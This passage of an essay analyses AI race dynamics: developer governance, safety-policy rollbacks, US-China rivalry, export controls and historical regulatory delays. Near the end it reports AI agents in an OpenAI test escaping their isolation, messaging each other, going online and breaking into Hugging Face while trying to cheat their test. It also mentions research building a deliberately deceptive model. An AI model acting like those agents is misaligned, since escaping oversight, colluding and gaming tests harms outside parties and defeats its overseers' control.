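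Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on the same process. Mowshowitz understands the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept a limit, but only one that also bound its rivals, which would make the two positions compatible.

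He may underrate what Anthropic was willing to do alone. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company disclosed in the same prospectus that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, and Amodei presented the delay to the public as an example for others only after the listing.

Risk warnings are poor evidence of how much safety work costs. Companies list almost every danger their lawyers can think of, because shareholders can't easily sue over a loss the company warned them about. But the passage on safety also gives Anthropic's managers some freedom to go slower than rivals, since anyone who bought the shares was warned that the company might do so.

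Shareholders have so far shown no sign of objecting to the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei's announcement made news. But index funds had to buy the stock at the end of that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### What governance can and can't resist

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted unusual legal structures to stop investors from having final control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This protects directors who choose caution from the accusation that they neglected profit, but it doesn't require them to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors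 balance these interests, so members of the public can't, even if they think the company's haste endangers them.

A Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders control Anthropic. The trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the management for going too slowly, even if they all vote to. The founders are harder to restrain. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate oversight than to AI safety.

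Such arrangements change who decides and whose interests count. In terms of the two-developer example, they can change the payoffs the people in charge care about. But they can't stop a customer from leaving, release the company from a contract, or make a rival wait.

Staff and business partners can also defeat a board's formal control, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute wasn't openly about speed, but any board that wants to slow a company down now has to consider whether its staff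 would stay. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

### Researchers and what they want

The OpenAI staff had this power because an AI company depends on a small number of people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and by its own count, its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. Many of them could find work at a rival within days. A company that kept its researchers from the most interesting experiments, or gave them fewer chips, would risk losing its most ambitious researchers.

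Staff who want more caution can leave too, but their departure doesn't necessarily slow anything down. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and said they left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. This added another frontier developer to the race, because the new company believed it could lead on safety only by building advanced models itself. One project Vox describes supports this view. It involved making a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception, which is hard to test on a weak model.

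Some of the push for speed would remain even without rivals. Amodei writes that he moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. A scientist with that hope wants progress even if nobody else is working on it. Pay has a similar effect, since employees who own shares gain when the company grows. At Anthropic, an employee's special voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. But employees who pledge shares also have reason to want a high share price, because the charity will receive more.

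### Three decisions that rivals changed

At three large developers, a rival's behaviour, or the prospect of it, changed a decision about safety or speed.

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because a bad answer could damage its reputation. But in January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing new technology. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March.

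Google called Bard an experiment and said public feedback would help it improve the system's quality and safety. But Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees who had tested Bard thought it was not ready, and that one had asked colleagues not to launch it. At first, ChatGPT mainly affected when Google released technology it already had. By that April, it had also affected how fast Google developed new capabilities. Google merged its two main AI laboratories that month, and its chief executive said this would significantly accelerate progress.

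In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

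One can defend the clause by arguing that holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the last condition still lets standards fall step by step, because each company can stay slightly above the least careful one while all of them get worse. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised another part of the revision, saying it had quietly dropped a requirement to test some customised versions of the company's models.

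Anthropic had made the firmest promise of the three. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, listed the change among nine complaints against the company, along with its computing deals and its heavy spending on automating research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's long reply and summarises its defence of the new policy as a need for flexibility. Amodei also called several of the other practices on the list, such as the computing deals, ordinary business.

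Later events partly support Amodei, because Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn with no pledge requiring it to. But when a company keeps its options open, its rivals can't be sure what it will do. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer slows down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same, and a public promise can provide some of that confidence. If rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, however, a binding promise to pause would only have shown them when they could overtake it.

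### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive companies to cut back on safety, but argues that it can also raise standards. He calls this the "race to the top". A developer publishes safety techniques that others can copy, adopts practices that attract good recruits and customers, and tells the public about the risks so that society can oversee the industry better. Rivals then match it to avoid losing staff and business. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

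Safety policies are good evidence that companies copy one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. No law required these policies. But the weaker versions of them published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that standards can also fall when companies watch each other.

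A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to taking on such evaluators, and OpenAI matched the commitment. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because each has trade secrets to protect.

In October, Amodei defended his strategy with a list of safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). They included holding back its Mythos model for about four months and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

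It is weaker evidence for the race to the top, which requires rivals to follow. Two of Amodei's own examples suggest that they often don't. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many harmless questions from biologists, and he says that competitors promote their own models as more permissive. He also says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which leaves those sales open to rivals.

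Competition probably puts less pressure on precautions that recruits and customers value. Using outside evaluators appeals to potential recruits and costs the company little revenue, while a filter that rejects legitimate work annoys paying customers. This fits the earlier finding that competition puts the most pressure on precautions customers don't notice or won't pay for. Slowing development is probably one of these, since customers notice only that the next model is late.

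Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic tries to be at or near the front in order to influence the industry, which leads other companies to hurry towards superintelligence as well as copy its safety practices. Speeding up development might be worthwhile if those practices were good enough, but he thinks even the best of them are far from adequate to protect the world.

Amodei acknowledges the tension and concedes that a company can lead by example from behind, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying in front, because a developer in second place would lose some influence over safety but would also do less to speed up its rivals. Anthropic has defended its position more bluntly, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark was on Calvin's list, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

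## Rivalry between the United States and China

Anthropic defends its position at the front of AI development partly by pointing to what less careful rivals would do in that position. American officials and executives similarly argue that China would take the lead in AI if the United States slowed down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the former Trump official David Sacks promoted this view on the day in September 2026 when Amodei published his essay on pacing. Amodei accepts a milder version, writing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

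The argument that rivalry with China forces the United States to develop AI quickly depends on three premises: China is racing for the same goal, a short lead would be decisive, and China would not slow down in return. If China wants something else, the United States risks less by waiting. If a short lead brings no lasting advantage, the United States would lose little by giving it up. If China would slow down too, the United States could go slowly and keep its lead.

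### What China is racing for

China's government has spent much less on AI than one would expect of a state in an all-out race. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) puts China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion from four American companies. President Xi Jinping was trying to cool investment at the time, because officials feared a glut of AI products and a price war like the one among Chinese makers of electric cars. Many new data centres were partly idle. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI, rather than for how capable it should become.

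Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond that, at superintelligence. Low spending is also ambiguous evidence, since a country that can't buy the best chips will spend less on them even if it wants to race.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Washington lets China buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, China is giving up some speed in AI development now so that it can rely on its own chips later. That suggests a long competition over who controls the technology more than a sprint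 to build superintelligence first.

### How long the American lead would last

Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the recent rate of progress, seven months is about 8 points on Epoch's index. The true gap may be wider, because American developers sometimes hold back their best models. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Anthropic estimated that others would take six to 18 months to match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

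A seven-month lead allows a substantial slowdown. Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed and China maintains its pace. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they went at half speed, it would take 14 months, and at three-quarters speed, 28. In each case, the Americans would end up seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced would use about a fifth of the seven-month lead.

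An American slowdown would probably also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American research. Anthropic accuses them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 per cent of China's progress came from following American models, and that this part slowed in proportion when the Americans did. The Americans could then delay by nearly 12 months in total before losing the lead. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share, but it is unlikely to be zero.

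### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. This appeals to people who want a slower pace, because a longer lead leaves more room for caution. Anthropic wants the US government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI developers.

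Phenomenal World argues that US export controls on AI chips have failed. Either DeepSeek built its R1 model without restricted chips, in which case Chinese progress doesn't depend on them, or it obtained them illegally, in which case the controls don't work. This overlooks a third possibility, that the controls slow China down without stopping it. A company can make one impressive model with few chips and still lack enough to train many models or serve many customers. Since 2022, China has received only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States.

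Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against the rentals with a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. China threatened countermeasures, but a week later extended its own pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need.

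American policy has not matched the belief that a lead of a few months is decisive. Bessent has said that "if we don't win in AI" then "it's game over". Yet in 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, and then allowed them after the company's chief executive lobbied the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A government that expected the next few months to be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival any useful chips. The administration seems to be balancing the lead against export earnings and good relations with Beijing.

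### When a short lead is decisive

Being first with a major technology has rarely given a country lasting power over others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives electricity, cars and computers as examples. They made some inventors and companies rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and today every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version.

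Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming within days. He doubts this will happen while computing power limits progress. He also argues that safety matters most in a fast takeoff, because nobody would have time to correct a system between one level of ability and the next. People who think the winner could take everything therefore have strong reasons to worry about safety. Those who dismiss the dangers of AI because they consider it an ordinary technology have little reason to worry about winning.

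He wrote the essay when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest main model, before AI systems did much AI research. If they come to do nearly all of it, a lead could grow instead of shrinking, even without an overnight takeoff. A temporary advantage can also matter in war. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a target's software, while a defender has to find and repair them all. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A country that had such a tool six months before its rival could do serious damage in that time.

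But doing damage falls far short of permanent control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet this neither stopped the Soviet Union from building its own nor gave the Americans control of Eastern Europe. A lead of months in AI would achieve more only if AI were much more decisive than the atomic bomb, or if the leading country were much more willing to use it than the United States was to use the bomb.

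### A race that talk helps to create

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, went further than Alexander in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of China racing towards superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, but that people in American companies and politics had spread the idea anyway. He warned that the idea could be self-fulfilling. If Americans speed up because they believe China is racing, Chinese leaders see a rival trying to gain power over them and have a reason to speed up too.

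After the American export controls began, Chinese chipmakers greatly increased their research and production. When Lutnick made his remark about addiction, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and the country's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Ferguson considers it rational for Beijing to fear that the United States will reach superintelligence first, because the Trump administration has declared "global AI dominance" its national strategy.

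The idea of a race with China is also useful to people with other goals. Leading the Future, a political group supported by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns against AI rules partly by arguing that such rules would let China gain superiority. It raised more than $125 million in a year. Its backers would have a commercial reason to oppose many of those rules even without competition from China.

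A race can be real however it began, which is the best reply to the view that American rhetoric created this one. By 2026 China had capable developers, a growing chip industry and good reason to distrust American intentions. It would still have all three if Americans stopped talking about a race. China's leaders could also change their minds quickly. If an American system gave its owners a large military advantage, China would probably try to copy it, whatever its earlier plans. American planners can't know what Xi intends, so they prepare for what China could do.

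This reply justifies watching China closely and keeping some lead, but not going as fast as possible. Preparing for the worst can bring it about, and the American lead is large enough to give some warning. American leaders have twice before feared that a rival was ahead when it was far behind.

### Two rivals that were behind

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of this in August 1939. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and had taken over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a small research programme. The Americans did not know about this decision, and did nearly all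 the building for their own bomb after it.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Soon afterwards, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, because the danger that had brought him there was gone. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their bomb in July, and in August they used two against Japan. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

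In a 1985 essay, Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb, but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Competition with Germany had started the project, but these other motives were enough to keep it going.

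The second case is the missile gap. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 long-range missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights.

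By September 1961, evidence from spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles, which was still too high, as the Soviets had only four. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. The American build-up continued anyway. By then the air force, manufacturers and members of Congress all had reasons to want more missiles, and some strategists thought a large force would make war less likely.

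A rival can also be further ahead than expected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had predicted. The United States knows more about China's AI than it knew about German physics or Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download and test. It is therefore less likely to badly misjudge China's present capability, though a secret military project could still come as a surprise. But in both the German and the Soviet missile cases, evidence that the rival was behind came late and did little to slow the American effort.

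### Where the two governments stand

Trump has repeatedly cited American leadership in AI as a reason not to restrain it. In May 2026 he postponed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a weaker version in June, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. At a summit in Washington in September, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the summit's results, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

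He was equally firm in November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, where he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needed watching.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations. At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* suggests that such a channel might help if one country's AI agents broke into sensitive systems in the other by accident, as OpenAI's agents had broken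 into websites elsewhere, because its government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this. Such an agreement would go further than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from the week before. That date was within the promised month, but news reports up to 24 November were too early to confirm that the dialogue took place.

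The published agenda for the talks does not include the pace of AI development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a speech in which Bessent said the Americans expected to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge. The talks therefore provide little evidence on whether China would slow down if the United States did, and neither government appears to have offered to slow down if the other did.

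### The case for arms control

Ferguson thinks the two countries should go much further and negotiate limits on AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. He argues that if China expects to fall further behind, and fears that the United States will use its lead for a crippling cyberattack, it may decide that acting first is safer than waiting. He suggests that it could try to gain control of Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It might not have to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over them.

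On this view, widening the lead could make the United States less safe. Ferguson adds that the country would struggle to sustain an arms race, since it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024 and has used up many of its missiles in a war with Iran. He proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, as governments restricted the spread of nuclear weapons from the late 1960s.

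Timing is an obvious difficulty. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but he expects China to want talks because it is behind and vulnerable. China's leaders would be hard to persuade to accept an agreement that froze the present gap, since they could suspect it was meant to keep China weak. The dialogue that began three months after his paper slightly favours his view, since China agreed to talk while behind. But talking about accidents is much easier than accepting limits, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Each side would also need a way to check the other's compliance.

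Ferguson's proposal might not slow development much even if both governments accepted it. Rules against spreading powerful models would mainly restrict third countries, criminals and public releases, while the United States and China could keep improving their own systems. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly limited how many countries had nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding long-range nuclear warheads for years.

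### How much of the pace rivalry explains

The US government paid for the atomic bomb, chose its purpose and ran the project. It has no such role in AI, where private companies decide what to train and raise most of the money from customers and investors. Even the armed forces depend on the companies' timetable. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, wants the Pentagon to start using new models within 30 days of their public release. That would speed up military adoption but not the release of the models.

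An American developer's most immediate rivals are other American companies. The lead among all developers has changed hands about every seven weeks, while China has been about seven months behind. A company that delayed a model by two months would therefore usually be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. If China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers, staff and investors.

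State rivalry matters more for government decisions. Fear of China is one of the main reasons American politicians give for not imposing the same limit on all US developers. Rivalry also helps explain China's effort to build a separate chip industry.

Fear of falling behind can't fully explain why the United States rejects even small restraints. A compulsory 30-day review of new models would shorten a seven-month lead over China by at most one month, and it would delay the models' release but not necessarily their development. Someone could still oppose the review because they fear it would lead to stricter rules, or because they want the largest possible lead. Trump also believes the technology is almost entirely good, which gives him reason to let it advance quickly whatever China does. A president who feared the technology more could have required the review in 2026, even with the same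 lead over China.

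## How societies have responded after a technology did harm

Political leaders who think a technology is almost entirely good may change their minds once it has hurt people. Past accidents and poisonings show how long governments take to restrain a technology once they have reason to, and what makes them act sooner.

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why societies tend to act late. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". By then factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and the companies that profit from it will defend it. This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

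Collingridge saw some hope of controlling technology. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, and build many small units instead of a few large, specialised ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is more optimistic and argues that industrial democracies have managed most environmental and safety risks well since the 1970s. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way, as when smoke from a new engine behaves much like smoke from an old one. Even so, carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone made them build cleaner ones.

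### Four cases

In four well-documented cases, the time from the first serious warning to a binding American rule ranged from 11 months to 49 years.

| Technology | First serious warning | First binding US rule | Later milestone | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1817 | 1838 (21 years) | Stricter US law, 1852 (35 years) | Thousands of deaths |
| Thalidomide | November 1961 | October 1962 (11 months) | None | More than 10,000 children with birth defects worldwide |
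| Leaded petrol | October 1924 | 1973 (49 years) | Last country ends road sales, 2021 (97 years) | Lower intelligence in children; early deaths from heart disease |
| Ozone-depleting gases | June 1974 | 1978 (4 years) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13 years) | Spring ozone over Antarctica down by about a third by 1984 |

These lags depend on what counts as a warning. Doctors had reported that thalidomide damaged adults' nerves by the end of 1960, nearly two years before the American law. The lags are also a poor guide to whether a rule worked, as the steamboat laws show.

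Boiler explosions killed thousands of people between 1816 and 1852, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002). In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended precautions, which the state legislature ignored. Alabama and several other states later passed inspection laws, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them virtually ineffective, because each covered only travel within one state. Congress could regulate traffic between states, but it hesitated. Steamboat owners objected, experts disagreed about why boilers burst, and many members doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

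In 1838 the U.S. Congress had federal judges appoint inspectors, who examined steamboats on request. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, describes the rules as loosely worded. Explosions continued. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stricter law. The new law created nine supervising inspectors and denied papers to any passenger steamer that didn't comply.

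The statistical analysis in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* shows that the 1852 steamboat law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. It also shows that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and suggests that government research on boilers may have done more good than either law. So a long delay before regulation doesn't prove that nobody was reducing the danger.

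### What made governments quick or slow

Thalidomide produced the fastest response because its harm was easy to see. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. Such defects were normally rare, so the cases stood out, and they appeared within months of a mother taking the drug. Doctors could also easily prescribe another sedative.

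Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug. But the United States had an agency that could enforce a stricter law, and Senator Estes Kefauver had a stalled drug bill ready. After newspapers reported in July 1962 how narrowly the country had escaped, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months. Since then, companies have had to prove that a drug works before selling it.

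Leaded petrol did harm that people could not see, so no parent could trace a child's difficulty at school to passing cars. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had begun to limit lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the devices that cleaned other pollutants from exhaust.

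Ozone-depleting gases had no visible victims either, yet governments agreed on international limits 13 years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in *Nature*. One reason was that a few chemical companies produced most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986. A few companies controlled the lead additive too, but the substitute for it was alcohol, which anyone could make and nobody could patent. Having few producers seems to speed up regulation when they can profit from the alternative. When they can't, it seems to slow regulation down, because a small group of companies can easily organise against a rule.

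The Montreal Protocol also dealt with competition by restricting trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that hadn't joined, so a company couldn't gain much by moving production abroad. American states had lacked similar power over steamboats from elsewhere.

### False alarms

Historians often choose cases like these because the warnings proved right, which makes early action look wise. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of such histories, and Needleman co-wrote its chapter on leaded petrol. Another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, blames delay on businesses that fear short-term costs and on scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. According to Cambridge Network's summary of the opposing case, critics see precaution as a crude tool for stopping new technologies.

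To test that criticism, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which governments had allegedly regulated something harmless, as Irish Environment describes. They confirmed only four. One was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Another was the artificial sweetener saccharin, which caused cancer in rats by a process that doesn't occur in people. Most of the other alleged false alarms involved real risks, unsettled science, or warnings that had never led to regulation.

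More than 5 per cent of warnings may be false. Hansen and Tickner studied critics' complaints, not a random sample of warnings, and some of the unsettled risks may yet prove harmless. Their count also leaves out excessive reactions to real dangers. A country that responded to Chernobyl by burning more coal, for example, may have lost more lives than it saved. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection that about 4,000 people will die early from radiation released at Chernobyl, the worst nuclear power accident. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

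### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

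The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Many kept going after they had an answer that would have passed. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. Somebody at the company knew enough to justify concern while control was still easy, since OpenAI could have stopped the tests, but that knowledge didn't reach the people who could act on it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related system failure in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, about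 eight weeks after the early signs and four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

### What governments had done by December

Officials began asking questions within weeks. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). One of those states, Alabama, opened its own investigation in August (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley began another in September (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

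Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. Liability would give a developer a reason to be careful without directly limiting how fast it works, but only if the developer can pay for the damage and people survive to sue.

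The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

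Like the steamboat act of 1838, the accord relies on inspection before anyone has set strict standards. It is weaker than the act because it is not a law. Audits could still be useful if they show what the standards should be, much as research on boilers did.

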